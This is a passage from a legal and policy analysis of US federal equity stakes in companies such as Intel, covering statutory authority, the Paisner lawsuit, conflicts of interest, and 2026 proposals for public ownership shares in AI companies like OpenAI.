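The DFC statute is also the best evidence that other agencies lack authority to own shares, because it shows that Congress grants this power expressly when it wants an agency to have it. The Office of Legal Counsel argued similarly about Natcast, listing statutes in which Congress had expressly told agencies to create corporations. The fiscal 2026 defense act strengthens the inference because it enlarged the DFC, which may buy equity, but left equity off the list for the Pentagon's fund.

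### Minority stakes and majority control

The answer to Harrell's second question depends mainly on the Government Corporation Control Act of 1945. Congress passed the act because agencies had been setting up companies to do government work, which put the spending beyond congressional oversight. Under the act, an agency may "establish or acquire a corporation to act as an agency" only under a law "specifically authorizing the action".

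For an existing company, the Office of Legal Counsel takes "acquire" to mean gaining a controlling interest. Commerce's stake in Intel is far below a controlling interest, and the voting agreement leaves its votes to the board. The Pentagon's announced stake in MP Materials is 15 percent, including the shares it can buy under its warrant. The golden share in U.S. Steel lets the government block certain decisions, but Nippon owns all the common stock and runs the company.

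A majority stake would raise a different question, because the agency would then have acquired the company. Its legality would depend on whether the company was acting as an agency and, if so, whether Congress had specifically approved. Harrell notes that the one court to consider the act's scope leaned toward the test the Supreme Court applied to Amtrak, the passenger railroad, in 1995. The Supreme Court looked at whether the government had created the corporation to pursue public goals and kept permanent power to appoint most of its directors. A chipmaker that sells to private customers for profit would probably not meet that test even if the government owned 51 percent, though it would come closer if the government used its majority to run a public program through the company.

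A shareholder can also control a company with less than 50 percent of its stock. The Office of Legal Counsel uses the term "functional control" and cites research on shareholders who dominate a company with a small minority of its stock. The Pentagon's 40 percent stake in a smelting venture with Korea Zinc, a South Korean metals company, is the deal most vulnerable to this argument. The stake could also be challenged if the Pentagon helped create the venture, because the Office of Legal Counsel held that an agency can "establish" a corporation without controlling it. However, the law would apply only if the venture acted as an agency, and smelting metal for sale does not look like government work.

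### The administration's best argument

The case for the deals, put as strongly as possible, has three premises:

1. The company agreed to issue the shares.
2. Congress appropriated the money that paid for them.
3. The statute does not exclude equity.

The companies formally agreed to give the government shares, but a company's agreement cannot give an agency a power that Congress withheld. The Supreme Court made a related point in a 1947 case about federal crop insurance. A government agent had told Idaho farmers that their wheat qualified for insurance when the regulations said otherwise. The Court held that the government did not have to pay, because anyone who deals with the government takes the risk that its official is exceeding his authority. Consent does little more than protect the government from a claim that it seized the shares.

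The second premise is also largely true, but agencies may spend an appropriation only on the purposes Congress provided it for. If Congress provided CHIPS Act money to get factories built, Commerce has to explain how buying shares served that purpose after it dropped the conditions on factory construction.

The third premise is true of the CHIPS Act and Title III, but has been doubtful for the Industrial Base Fund since December 2025. Even where it is true, the argument needs a fourth premise, that an agency may do whatever its statute does not exclude. The law treats private citizens that way, but a federal agency has only the powers that Congress gives it.

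The administration's best reply is that Congress gave Commerce the power to set the terms of its assistance. The Biden administration used that power to require companies with grants above $150 million to share unexpectedly high returns with the government. If Commerce may demand part of a factory's cash, demanding part of the company seems to differ only in degree. This is a good argument for taking a financial interest, but a weaker one for taking voting common stock, which gives the government a stake in the whole company and not only in the project it paid for.

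A court has considered a similar argument once, in a case over the rescue of the insurer AIG. In 2015 a federal judge ruled that the Federal Reserve had no power to demand nearly 80 percent of AIG as a condition of its emergency loan, even though AIG's board had accepted the terms. He awarded the shareholders nothing, because the company would have gone bankrupt without the loan. An appeals court threw out the ruling in 2017 because it found that the claim belonged to AIG, which had decided not to sue. The 2015 ruling is therefore not a precedent, but it shows that a judge can hold a stake unlawful because the statute doesn't mention equity, even if the company agreed to it.

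### The steel seizure of 1952

In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his Commerce Secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The owners sued, and within two months the Supreme Court ruled, 6 to 3, that the President needed authority from Congress or the Constitution and had it from neither.

Truman seized the steel mills in 1952 against their owners' wishes, whereas Intel, MP Materials and U.S. Steel all signed agreements. The administration can also cite statutes that arguably cover its deals, while Truman's lawyers relied mainly on the President's inherent powers. A court would therefore be deciding what a statute means, a smaller question than the scope of those powers.

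The two situations are more alike in how Congress acted beforehand. The Court gave weight to Congress's rejection in 1947 of a proposal to authorize seizures in labor disputes. The closer parallel is the budget office's request for the Pentagon, which sought a power that Congress did not grant. The Sanders–Warren amendment is a poor one because it would have imposed a duty. Justice Robert Jackson wrote in a concurrence that a President's power is weakest when he acts against the will of Congress. Opponents would cite the failed request to argue that the Pentagon's stakes fall into that category.

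### When consent stops being consent

Records from a shareholder lawsuit show how Commerce obtained Intel's agreement. By March 2025 the administration had paused the rest of Intel's grants to renegotiate them, according to TechSpot's *Intel was told the government's 10% stake wasn't up for negotiation* (2026). Trump called for Tan's resignation on August 7 and met him on August 11. Later that month David Shapiro, the Commerce lawyer who now sits on U.S. Steel's board, warned Intel's chief financial officer against the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation". *‘Rejection will have consequences’* (Stan, 2026) quotes this from Intel's notes of the call, which WIRED first reported. Shapiro accepted that the board could refuse, but said that refusal would have consequences he could not predict. The minutes record that the directors found the economic terms unattractive, but they approved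 the deal two days later.

Hard bargaining is legal, even when one side is far stronger. Under ordinary contract law, a party can escape an agreement for duress if the other side made an improper threat that left no reasonable alternative. A threat to withhold money already owed is more likely to qualify than a threat to withhold new subsidies, which normally would not because nobody has a right to them. By the end of June 2025, Intel had requested $850 million for completed work, and the government had not yet paid it. Most of the rest depended on future milestones, so the duress argument is much stronger for the $850 million than for the whole $8.9 billion.

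Intel could in theory have refused and sued for the $850 million. It is debatable whether that was a reasonable alternative for a company that had lost $19 billion the year before and would have been suing its own regulator. But duress only gives the victim a right to cancel the agreement, and Intel has not tried to. It took the money, praised the agreement in public and is defending it in court. Intel's lawyers argue that the board negotiated better terms, including the immediate release of the grants.

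Threats to deny a license or approval also raise a constitutional problem. In 1987 California had demanded that a couple let the public cross their beachfront land in return for a building permit, and the Supreme Court held that such a demand must serve the same purpose as the permit rule. In 2015 the Court ruled for raisin growers whom the government had required to hand over part of their crop before they could sell the rest. It refused to treat permission to sell raisins as a special benefit that the government could exchange for property.

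The golden share meets this standard better than a demand for stock in exchange for a license would. Most of its vetoes concern what a foreign owner might do to a steelmaker, which is the risk that CFIUS was reviewing. Taking a tenth of a chipmaker's shares would do nothing to keep its chips from a foreign army, so it would look more like a payment for the export license. The export control law also forbids fees for license applications, and lawyers have cited this rule against the Nvidia and AMD payments. But courts have applied the 1987 test mainly to land, and they usually defer to the government on national security. A company that wanted to rely on the test would also have to refuse the demand, or sue afterwards and risk being denied its next license.

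### Who can sue

The companies with the clearest right to challenge a stake are usually the least likely to do it, because they do not want to return the federal money they accepted. A company has six years to bring most money claims against the federal government, so a future Intel board could in principle sue until August 2031, though it would have to explain why Intel had kept the money for so long.

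Taxpayers generally cannot sue over how the government spends money, and individual members of Congress rarely can. Harrell suggests three possible plaintiffs: a company that lost a grant or license because it refused to give up shares, a competitor of a company with a federal stake, and a shareholder whose holding the deal diluted.

Press thinks competitors' best chance to challenge a stake is in defense procurement. Federal law requires "full and open competition" for contracts and lets losing bidders protest in court. A rival of L3Harris could argue that the Pentagon cannot judge bids impartially when it owns part of one bidder. No court has decided such a case, and a victory might overturn only the contract, not the stake. But the protest would at least force the Pentagon to defend its authority before a judge.

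Shareholders normally cannot sue on their own behalf for harm to the company, because that claim belongs to the company. The AIG suit failed for this reason. A shareholder can instead bring a derivative suit, which is a suit on the company's behalf when its directors will not sue. The shareholder must first ask the board to act or show that asking would be futile.

### The lawsuit over the Intel stake

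Richard Paisner, an Intel shareholder, brought such a suit in Delaware's Court of Chancery on March 5, 2026. Paisner (2026), in *Verified Stockholder Derivative Complaint*, names as defendants Intel's 12 directors, Lutnick and the Commerce Department. Intel itself is a defendant only in form, because Paisner is suing largely on its behalf. He makes four claims:

- the directors breached their duties to Intel by approving the deal without proper information or any study of the alternatives;
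- they wasted the company's assets by giving away stock for money it already had a right to receive;
- the agreement is void because no law lets the government acquire the shares;
- the voting agreement diluted other shareholders' votes and handed the benefit to the directors.

The last is a direct claim for harm to Paisner himself. He wants the court to cancel the government's shares and warrant and to award damages. Those shares, including the ones in escrow, were worth about $26 billion at the December 2 price.

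The third claim matters most for other companies because, if no statute authorizes the purchase, the deal fails however careful and willing Intel's directors were. Paisner points out that the board had no legal opinion certifying that the agreement was lawful, and that Intel warned investors it might not be. He also alleges that Intel's law firm, Skadden, had a conflict of interest because it had promised $100 million of free legal work for causes the administration supported.

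The claim of waste is harder to sustain. Courts rarely find waste when a company received anything of real value, and Commerce waived milestones that Intel might have missed and paid the grants early. Paisner quotes Trump's boast that he "PAID ZERO" for the shares, but Trump's description of the bargain does not establish what the cash was worth to Intel. Paisner also portrays the directors as too frightened to resist, which is somewhat at odds with his charge that they bargained for control of the government's votes. Both could be true, but Intel can cite that bargaining as an example of the board negotiating.

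Bloomberg Law's *Intel's Sale of 10% Stake to US Challenge Moves to Federal Court* (2026) reports that Commerce moved the case to federal court in Delaware on April 10. On May 21, Intel's side and Commerce each asked Judge Richard Andrews to dismiss it, according to the docket in Justia's *Paisner v. Tan et al* (2026). The Justice Department argues that the CHIPS Act expressly allows the arrangement, according to TechSpot, which cites the Daily Journal. That claim goes further than Harrell, who found no express words allowing or forbidding it.

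The judge is due to hear the case on December 10, 2026, and had not ruled on the motions by early December. He could dismiss the suit without deciding whether the stake is lawful, for instance by finding that Paisner should have gone to the board first. If he lets the third claim proceed, Commerce will have to defend its reading of the CHIPS Act in detail, and the companies that signed letters of intent will have a reason to wait.

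### Bills to authorize or limit the stakes

Congress could settle most of this by legislating, and the current proposals would grant the power and restrict it. Williams (2026) reported in *Pentagon's growing role as an investor draws new scrutiny on Capitol Hill* that senators proposed limits on the Pentagon's investments in June 2026. By September, according to Press, the Senate had passed a defense bill for fiscal 2027 that would give equity authority to the Office of Strategic Capital. The bill would also forbid using the Industrial Base Fund for equity, cap the amount invested and limit the fields in which the Pentagon could take stakes. Congress was still working on the final defense bill in early December.

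The other vehicle is the renewal of the DPA, which Congress had to pass by September 30, 2026 to keep the act's main powers in force. A former head of industrial base policy at the Pentagon wrote in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump Administration’s Dealing in Companies Is on Shaky Ground* that Congress was considering using the renewal to give the President formal authority to take stakes. The former official supports equity as a tool but wants Congress to define when the government may use it and to outlaw conflicts of interest.

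It matters which law grants the power to take equity, because the Defense Production Act (DPA) can be applied so broadly. In October, the administration was directing money under the act to energy projects, including a gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York, according to Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026). In the Cato Institute's *The Defense Production Act*, Grabow (2026) argues that Presidents of both parties have stretched "national defense" until the act became a general tool for subsidizing favored industries. An equity power in the act could extend to almost any industry a President called essential, whereas the Senate's defense bill would limit the power to one office and certain fields.

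In 2025, Harrell proposed a stricter approach in which Congress would bar agencies from using appropriated money to buy shares, or from requiring shares in return for payments, unless a law specifically authorized equity. This ban would have stopped the Intel deal but not the golden share, for which the government paid nothing. Congress would need a separate rule to control stakes that agencies obtain through licenses and approvals.

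A new law could also affect the existing deals. Congress can approve past purchases retroactively if it says so clearly. If it grants the power only for future purchases, Paisner and other challengers will argue that the agencies lacked it before.

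## The government as both owner and regulator

Owning shares in companies it regulates would give the government a conflict of interest even if Congress clearly authorized every agency to buy them. The government gains when such a company does well, but it must sometimes make decisions that hurt the company, such as fining it or refusing it a license. The Commerce Department has this conflict with Intel because it holds the government's shares and also controls exports of advanced chips.

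If the Commerce Department refused an export license and Intel's market value fell by $10 billion, the government would lose about $800 million on paper, because it owns a little over 8 percent of the company. The loss would hardly matter to the Treasury, but it might matter to officials who have presented the stake as a triumph.

The conflict could lead officials to favor the company, to use the government's stake for political pressure, or to make money for themselves.

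### Favoring the company

After the deal, senior officials helped Intel look for customers. Commerce Secretary Lutnick met repeatedly with Tim Cook of Apple, Elon Musk of Tesla and Jensen Huang of Nvidia to push them to work with Intel, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Trump Personally Brokered the Apple-Intel Deal* (2026). Trump also told Cook at the White House, "I like Intel." This account is second-hand, from the host of a technology talk show. But it fits Stan's report that David Shapiro, the Commerce lawyer, told Intel before the deal to consider how much the administration's support could be worth, for instance in winning customers.

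None of this is necessarily improper. Intel's factories need outside customers to survive, and a government without shares might have made the same calls. But Nvidia needs the Commerce Department's permission to sell advanced chips to China, so Huang could hardly treat a suggestion from Lutnick like one from an ordinary shareholder, even if Lutnick never mentioned licenses.

Nvidia closed a $5 billion investment in Intel in December 2025. Semafor credits the government's stake with prompting a series of private investments. Investors may have thought that federal backing made Intel safer, or they may have wanted to please the administration, and outsiders can't easily tell which. International Business Times' *Intel Stock Falls More Than 5% as Chip Sell-Off Erases Thursday Gains* (2026) describes unconfirmed reports that Tesla is in talks about having Intel make its AI chips. A deal would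 raise the same doubt about Tesla's motives.

Bending a rule for Intel would be more serious than finding it customers, and there is no public evidence that Commerce has relaxed an export control to protect its Intel shares. Datta describes how the temptation could arise. If Intel designed a cutting-edge chip, the government would profit as a shareholder from sales to China that both US political parties want to limit. China could also tell its companies to stop buying from Intel, knowing this would hurt a US government investment.

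Favoritism can also harm competitors. In *State Capitalism in America*, Sandler points to the extra barriers a new chipmaker faces when the federal government is backing Intel. Datta adds that companies may seek a federal shareholder just to keep up with rivals that have one, even if they don't need the money. Seven chip and electronics firms signed letters of intent with Commerce in the summer of 2026, but the government was also offering them support, so their motives are unclear.

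### Ownership as political pressure

At Intel, most of the known pressure, including Trump's call for Tan's resignation and Shapiro's warning, came before the government owned any shares, so government ownership can't have caused it.

The clearest use of ownership rights is Lutnick's intervention over the Granite City steelworks. He applied pressure, but he relied on a veto over plant closures to prevent what looked like one. An official using that veto to get something unrelated to steel would be more worrying, but no such case is publicly known.

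Companies may also adapt without any threat. Intel CEO Lip-Bu Tan had the company's government affairs team report directly to him early in his tenure, and in December 2025 Intel announced that a Trump economic adviser would lead the team, according to Modern Diplomacy's *How Intel CEO Lip-Bu Tan Won Trump’s Backing* (2025). This is weak evidence of the stake's influence, because companies without a federal shareholder also hire people with political connections. The Spokesman-Review reported in September 2025 that Trump's wider economic interventions, which included tariff threats as well as stakes, had made companies nervous.

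The government has used shares to direct companies before. Datta notes that the Reconstruction Finance Corporation, a Depression-era agency, held voting rights in thousands of companies and used them to limit pay and replace officers. The voting agreement at Intel limits the government's use of formal votes, which leave a record that Congress and other shareholders can examine, but it does not limit informal influence such as telephone calls, which may leave no record.

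### Private gain by officials

In May 2026 the Office of Government Ethics released two reports on trades in an account in Trump's own name. They cover January through March and list 3,642 trades worth between $220 million and $750 million in total, according to the Miami Herald's *Trump brokerage bought Broadcom, Synopsys, Dell, Intel in Q1*. Oninvest reports that six of the trades involved Intel. Roytburg (2026) writes in *The U.S. government invested $27 billion in corporate stakes* that the Intel purchases began in March, about seven months after the government agreed to take its stake in the company.

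According to The UnPopulist's *Trump Routinely Buys Stock in Companies*, the White House replied that Trump's children manage his assets in a trust without his input and that "there are no conflicts of interest". The Trump Organization said that outside institutions have "sole and exclusive authority" over the trades. Those institutions use automated systems, according to a statement quoted by NOTUS. Roytburg noted in July that no one had alleged insider trading in the Intel shares.

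Critics have questioned the timing of other trades. The account bought between $1 million and $5 million of stock in Axon, which makes Tasers, two weeks before the immigration enforcement agency set out a plan to spend $220 million on them. Senator Warren's office (2026) published a letter to Trump in August that raised this purchase. But an account that makes about 60 trades a day will sometimes, by chance, buy shortly before good news, so the timing alone proves little.

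Trump's son Eric called the arrangement a "blind trust", according to Fortune (2026). In a normal blind trust, an independent trustee makes the decisions and the owner doesn't know what the trust holds. Trump's children are not independent of him, and he can see what the account bought in the public ethics reports. Most modern presidents have used trusts with independent trustees, or held index funds and Treasury bonds, according to Moneywise.

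Trump could profit when his administration found Intel a customer, even if he never chose a trade. The main criminal law on conflicts of interest would bar Lutnick from official work on a matter that affected his own investments, but it exempts the President. Insider trading law does apply to Presidents, but it would be hard to enforce here. A prosecutor would have to show that someone traded on confidential information, not just that the President owned shares in a company his administration promoted.

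### Has the Intel stake worked?

The government's Intel stake has worked as an investment so far. The government agreed to pay $8.9 billion for 433.3 million shares. Phillips (2026), in *The Government's $37 Billion Intel Round Trip Is a Warning*, calculates that they were worth about $61 billion at the peak on June 22, 2026, and about $24 billion on November 6. Roytburg put the value at $42 billion in late July. At the midday price of $59.70 on December 4, the shares were worth about $26 billion, $17 billion more than the government agreed to pay. All these figures include shares still in escrow.

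In July, Trump told CNBC, "I think we made 60 or $70 billion in eight months." The gain peaked at about $52 billion, and Commerce could not have collected it then because it had to keep the shares until August 27.

A fairer test is whether Intel has done better than other chip companies. The usual benchmark is the PHLX Semiconductor Index, which tracks 30 of them. EconoTimes' *PHLX Semiconductor Sector Index Retains 35.9% 2026 Gain After Dec. 2 Drop* (2026) gives the index's level at the end of 2025, and Ehsan's *Chip Stocks Plunge as the SOX Falls 6.4%* (2026) gives its June record and its close on December 4.

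| Period | Intel | Chip index |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 to June 22, 2026 | about +280% | +107% |
| June 22 to December 4, 2026 | −58% | −36% |
| End of 2025 to December 4, 2026 | +62% | +32% |

Intel's stock rose by about half between the signing of the deal and the end of 2025, and it has beaten the index in 2026. But it has also swung more than the index in both directions, as riskier stocks tend to do.

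Demand for AI data centers lifted much of the industry, so the rise does not show that the government's stake helped. Intel's data center and AI revenue grew 78 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026. Marvell, another chip company, reported 75 percent growth in data center revenue. AMD, Intel's main rival in processors, has no federal shareholder, and its stock was up 115 percent for the year by early December, according to Moadel.

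The effect of the stake cannot be isolated, because nobody can observe how Intel would have done with the original grants or infer it from the share price. Intel would have been due the same $8.9 billion under those grants, so only the earlier payment, looser conditions and administration's support can be attributed to the stake. Those may have mattered a good deal to a company that was short of cash and customers.

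A higher share price also does not show that the policy achieved its aim of getting more advanced chips made in the United States. Datta points out that Intel's value depends mostly on its processor design business, which had an operating margin of 26 percent. The foundry business, which runs the factories, lost more than $13 billion in 2024 and more than $10 billion in 2025. The government could therefore make a large profit on Intel even if the factories failed. It could also have to choose between helping the factories and protecting the value of its shares.

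Intel's foundry had an operating loss of $2.1 billion in the second quarter of 2026, smaller than its average quarterly loss in 2025, but outside customers still provided only about 5 percent of its revenue. Intel announced its Ohio plant in 2022 as a $20 billion investment, and the project had been delayed repeatedly before the government took its stake, as Fortune (2025) reported. Intel's finance chief expects its inventory of server chips to be nearly gone by the first quarter of 2027 and new capacity to arrive only late that year.

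There is no sign that the deal protected jobs either. Shortly before the deal, Tan was planning to cut Intel to about 75,000 workers by the end of 2025, a quarter fewer than a year earlier, according to Fortune (2025). The stake did not cause those cuts, but its terms did not require Intel to reverse them. The financial gain is clear, but factories take years to build, so fifteen months is too short a time to judge the industrial results.

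### What the public accounts leave out

The government publishes no single list of its holdings. A Treasury spokesperson told Roytburg that agencies report their equity interests "in different ways", depending on the law behind each stake. Outsiders, including the Council on Foreign Relations, have to work from public sources.

Those sources are good for Intel because listed companies must file important contracts with the Securities and Exchange Commission. Private companies such as Vulcan Elements and xLight do not file theirs, so the public knows least about the government's stakes in them, which are also the stakes an agency could most easily overpay for.

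The federal budget records what the government spends on shares but generally not the value of the shares it receives. If an agency lends a company $100 million and expects to lose $10 million after allowing for defaults and interest, the budget counts the loan as $10 million of spending. If the agency buys $100 million of shares instead, the budget counts the full $100 million, even if the agency expects to sell them at a profit.

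The federal budget counts share purchases in full, which makes them look expensive compared with loans. Datta says this discouraged the DFC from using its power to buy equity. The rule did not discourage the Intel deal, because the budget also counts grants in full, so Commerce could convert grants into shares at no extra budget cost.

The same rules make it easy to lose track of the investment after the purchase. Roytburg, citing research by William Henagan of the Council on Foreign Relations, writes that no budget document shows the rise in the Intel stake's value. A fall would be just as hard to find. The DFC records its stakes as investment assets, but it holds only a few of the recent stakes.

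The rescue fund of 2008 had much closer supervision. Congress created a special inspector general, who reported to it every quarter, and a separate oversight panel. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, also had a standing duty to examine the fund. Even so, the inspector general complained in 2009 that the Treasury was not telling taxpayers what companies did with the money.

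Roytburg found that the current portfolio has no equivalent of the supervision that covered the 2008 fund. Commerce and Defense have their own inspectors general, who can investigate individual deals, but nobody is responsible for reporting on all the deals together. This is partly because Congress added the supervision of the 2008 fund when it authorized the money, but it never passed a law to set up the current portfolio.

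### Do taxpayers deserve the gains?

Lutnick gave the simplest argument for the Intel deal when he told CNBC, "We should get an equity stake for our money," as Fortune (2025) reported. Set out in full, the argument runs:

1. When the government supports a risky company, taxpayers bear part of the risk of failure.
2. Whoever bears the risk of failure should share in the gains from success.
3. Grants and ordinary loans give taxpayers no share of those gains.
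4. Shares or warrants are a good way to provide one.

Congress has accepted this reasoning before. Representative William Green, a New York Republican, defended the Chrysler warrants in 1980, arguing that a private investor who took the same gamble would demand a reward. The government made about $300 million on the warrants. The 2008 rescue law also required the Treasury to obtain warrants or similar instruments so that taxpayers would benefit if share prices recovered.

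The first premise is stronger for a rescue loan than for a factory grant. Chrysler might have failed and left the government with the bill. A factory grant is closer to a payment for something the country wants, and the risk is that the factory is never built. Milestones address that risk directly, but Commerce dropped them at Intel to get shares.

Someone who accepts the second premise can still think taxpayers should take their gains in another form. Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, was asked in 2024 whether the government should profit from industrial policy, and he answered that jobs, clean energy and national security would be "real upside". On this view, if the government also demands shares, it is charging the company for producing the benefit that the government was paying for.

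The third premise leaves out taxes. If Intel earned an extra $10 billion, federal corporate tax at 21 percent would take $2.1 billion. An 8 percent stake would give the government a claim on about $630 million of the remaining $7.9 billion. The government is already entitled to more of Intel's profits as a tax collector than as a shareholder. The reply is that Intel can use past losses and tax credits to reduce its tax bill, perhaps for years, while its shares gain value as soon as investors expect profits.

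Free-market critics mostly dispute the fourth premise. The Cato Institute complains that companies can no longer refuse to take part. A private investor, by contrast, earns its return by offering terms that the company could turn down. If the government gets a discount by threatening to withhold support, it takes much of its gain from the other shareholders, many of whom are taxpayers themselves. Sandler objects that officials may also back the wrong company and so deny a better one its chance.

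Many progressives welcomed the stakes, but critics on the left object that the public got almost none of the control that normally comes with ownership. At Intel, the Commerce Department must usually vote with the board, and the department gave up the profit-sharing and workforce terms of the original grants. These critics argue that the government should have used its position to protect jobs or limit executive pay, as the Reconstruction Finance Corporation once did.

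The two criticisms are hard to satisfy together. Voting its shares actively would give the government the influence that the left wants and free-market critics fear. Staying passive would reduce the conflict of interest, but the shares would then do little that a profit-sharing clause could not. This is an argument for using the clause at a company like Intel, which Datta thinks could easily have raised equity from private investors. He prefers warrants to shares for such companies when the aim is to give taxpayers part of the gain.

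The case for government shareholding is stronger for young companies that are years away from revenue, especially if private investors avoid them because of risks that depend on war or trade policy. xLight, which is still developing its lasers, fits this description much better than Intel does. State shareholding is not limited to authoritarian governments, since France, Britain, Ireland and Belgium all have public funds that invest for strategic purposes, as Sandler notes.

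It is also unclear how any gains would reach taxpayers. Intel suspended its dividend in 2024, so the government receives no cash from its stake until it sells shares. Money from a sale would normally go into the Treasury's general fund, where few people would notice it. Sandler criticizes the lack of a clear way for taxpayers to receive the dividends and capital gains. Some proposals for AI companies would solve this by paying citizens directly.

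### Proposed safeguards

Datta wants each deal to include an exit plan from the beginning, with sales as automatic as possible. The government's shares in a startup could be the first sold when the company goes public, or a sale could begin once a factory reached a set level of production. Officials who don't decide whether or when to sell are harder to pressure and have less reason to protect the share price. But the government might have to sell in a slump. An exit date also suits equity stakes better than golden shares, which are meant to keep the government in control for as long as the risk lasts.

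An independent manager could hold the shares in the meantime. After the Federal Reserve's rescue of AIG, three trustees held and voted the government's stake for the Treasury's benefit. A similar arrangement at Intel would at least take the shares away from the department that controls chip exports. The manager could cast few votes freely, so it would mainly decide when to sell. But it could not stop a President or a cabinet secretary from calling Intel's customers.

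Sandler proposes that Congress subject the government's investments to the same antitrust review as large private mergers, with the Federal Trade Commission acting as an independent check on the rest of the executive branch. The commission's independence is now doubtful because Trump dismissed its two Democratic members in March 2025. Sandler also wants strict rules on confidential information for officials and advisers who work on the deals, and a role for the Securities and Exchange Commission in supervising them.

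Disclosure would be simpler, since Congress could require one public register of the price, voting terms, vetoes and current value of every stake, including those in privately held companies. To cover the conflicts described above, the register would also need to list officials' contacts with a company's potential customers, which securities filings would not reveal. Some terms would have to stay secret for security reasons, but Intel's published contract shows how much the government can disclose even when a company makes chips for the military.

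The most direct way to address officials' own investments would be to bar them from owning shares in any company where the government has a stake. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has called for a ban on stock trading by members of Congress since August 2025, but had not commented on Trump's trades when Moneywise reported on them. A ban that covered the President would need a new law, which Trump could veto.

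## Proposals for public shares in AI companies

In 2026 OpenAI, President Trump and Senator Bernie Sanders each suggested that the American public should own part of the companies that develop the most capable AI models. By early December Congress had passed no law on the subject, and neither OpenAI nor its rival Anthropic had announced a deal to give the government shares.

A public "stake" in AI companies can mean a share of the money alone or control as well. OpenAI proposed a fund that would pay citizens some of the money made from AI. Sanders wants the public to have half the votes at each company and seats on its board, as well as a share of the money. Trump has talked mostly about the money and has not published any terms.

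### From a policy paper to a 5 percent offer

In a 13-page paper on April 6, 2026, OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund, which would hold assets for citizens, to give everyone "a stake in AI-driven economic growth" (Goldman, 2026). OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), the web page that accompanies the paper, describes these ideas as "intentionally early and exploratory".

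Private talks about the idea began before the paper. *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (Deutscher, 2026) cites a CNBC report that by June White House officials had been discussing it with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, for more than a year.

On June 5, Trump told reporters that stakes in AI companies would almost be "a partnership with the American public", a remark that surprised technology executives, according to Axios' *Trump* (2026). That morning, David Sacks, until recently Trump's AI adviser, had attacked Sanders's plan as nationalization that would speed up a "corporate-government fusion", Fortune (2026) reported. Trump said he and Sanders were not far apart on the economics. But Trump was discussing voluntary stakes, while Sanders would compel the companies by law, as Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) points out.

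On June 10 Trump promised to meet "the top 12 or 15 executives" soon, though reports suggested the White House had not yet invited them (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Reveals Controversial Plan to Make Americans ‘Very Rich’*).

On July 2 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the government 5 percent of the company. A person familiar with the talks described them as very preliminary, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026). Altman wanted the other leading AI companies to give the same share (Moon, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, 2026). A single unnamed source told Reuters that Anthropic and the White House had not discussed a stake, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026).

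No further talks with either company had become public by early December. The White House had released no details as of July, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026), an August 28 briefing for Congress. OpenAI has therefore suggested a gift of shares but has not committed to one.

Anthropic has supported wider ownership in general, but there is no public sign that it has offered its own shares. In a policy paper quoted by Axios, it argued for "universal pre-distributive capital accounts", which would give people investments of their own, with priority for workers whose jobs are exposed to AI. Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, has called for federal checks to deal with unemployment caused by AI, which would not require the government to own shares.

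### What OpenAI would give

OpenAI would donate the shares. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* puts the stake under discussion at 1 to 5 percent. The April paper described a fund that would invest in "diversified, long-term assets", including AI developers and companies in other industries that use AI. The fund could pay its returns to households.

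The value of a fund started with only a gift of OpenAI shares would depend on that one company until other labs contributed or the fund sold some of the shares. Selling is harder while OpenAI has no stock market listing.

The reported terms cover the returns on the shares. They include no board seats or vetoes and do not specify who would vote the shares. The government and OpenAI would have to agree on this, perhaps through a voting agreement like Intel's.

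Administration officials also discussed putting AI shares into Trump Accounts, according to a Semafor report that eWeek's *Washington Wants a Piece of the AI Boom* summarizes. These investment accounts for children began taking contributions in July 2026. The law currently rules out the idea because the accounts may hold only funds that track the overall US stock market, as the White House's *Landmark Dell Gift Supercharges Trump Accounts for America’s Kids* (2025) explains. If a lab lists its shares and joins a market index, the children will own a little of it even without a gift from the company. Trump Accounts also leave out adults, the people most likely to lose a job to AI.

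### What Sanders would take

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* on June 18. The bill would require AI companies to pay a tax in newly issued shares, enough to give the Treasury 50 percent of each company. A company with 100 shares would have to issue another 100. Its existing owners would keep their shares but own half as much of the company. The government would get half of every class of stock, so founders could not keep control through a class with extra votes.

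Under Sen. Bernie Sanders' bill to create an AI sovereign wealth fund, whenever a company issues more shares after the initial tax, even to its own employees, it must issue the same number to the Treasury. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from the senator's office, describes the tax as one-time, which is not quite right given this continuing requirement.

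If a company worth $1.25 trillion, half owned by the fund, sells $20 billion of new shares to investors, it must also give the fund $20 billion of shares for free. The fund's holding rises from $625 billion to $635 billion, while that of the other existing owners falls from $625 billion to $615 billion. Raising $20 billion therefore costs those owners $10 billion, a heavy charge in an industry that constantly needs new capital.

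The tax would apply to companies with more than $200 million a year in revenue from AI data centers, AI hardware, advanced robotics, or models trained with at least 10^25 computing operations. That would cover many companies besides the frontier labs, including Nvidia and probably Intel. Companies that also do other business would have 90 days to separate the AI part, so Google could not keep its AI lab and its search engine under one owner. The tax would not phase in, so a company whose AI revenue rose from $199 million to $201 million would go from owing nothing to owing half of itself.

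A seven-member commission would vote the shares and elect as many directors as its votes allowed. The President would choose its members from lists supplied by congressional leaders, with no more than four from one party, and could remove them only for neglect, inefficiency or misconduct. The commission would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. The directors it elected could pursue those goals even if doing so reduced the company's profits. At Intel, by contrast, the Commerce Department must usually vote as the board recommends.

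The bill was still in committee in August, according to BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026). Roll Call (2026) judged it unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027. If a later Congress passed a similar bill, the companies or their shareholders might challenge it as unconstitutional, as the Congressional Research Service notes.

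### What each person would get

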